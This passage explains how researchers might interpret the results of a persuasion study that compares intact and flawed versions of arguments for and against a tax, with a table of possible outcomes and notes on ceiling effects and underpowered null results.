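The researchers could learn more from a difference in persuasion than psychologists can when they use pretested messages, because they know how the intact and damaged versions differ and that people on both sides recognise the difference. The table shows how they might interpret the main possible results.

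| Result | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Intact versions persuade more, for both conclusions and among both supporters and opponents | Recipients responded to how well the evidence supported the argument |
| Intact versions persuade more only when they argue against the recipient's view | Recipients checked unwelcome arguments more carefully than welcome ones |
| Both versions persuade equally, and recipients can identify the flaw when asked afterwards | Recipients could see the flaw, but it made little difference to them |
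| Both versions persuade equally, and recipients can't identify the flaw | Recipients missed the flaw, so the study can't tell whether they would have cared about it |
| Arguments that match a recipient's values persuade more, whichever version she reads | Recipients responded to value fit, whether or not they also responded to quality |

Only the top row would support the claim that people in general responded to quality. The researchers need arguments against the tax as well as for it, because a difference that appeared only in arguments for the tax might come from something peculiar to those texts. They also have to account for the limits of the scale, since a person who starts at 95 can move up only five points. If both versions appear equally persuasive, the researchers should report whether the data rule out the smallest difference they had said would matter, because a small study can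 easily miss a real effect.
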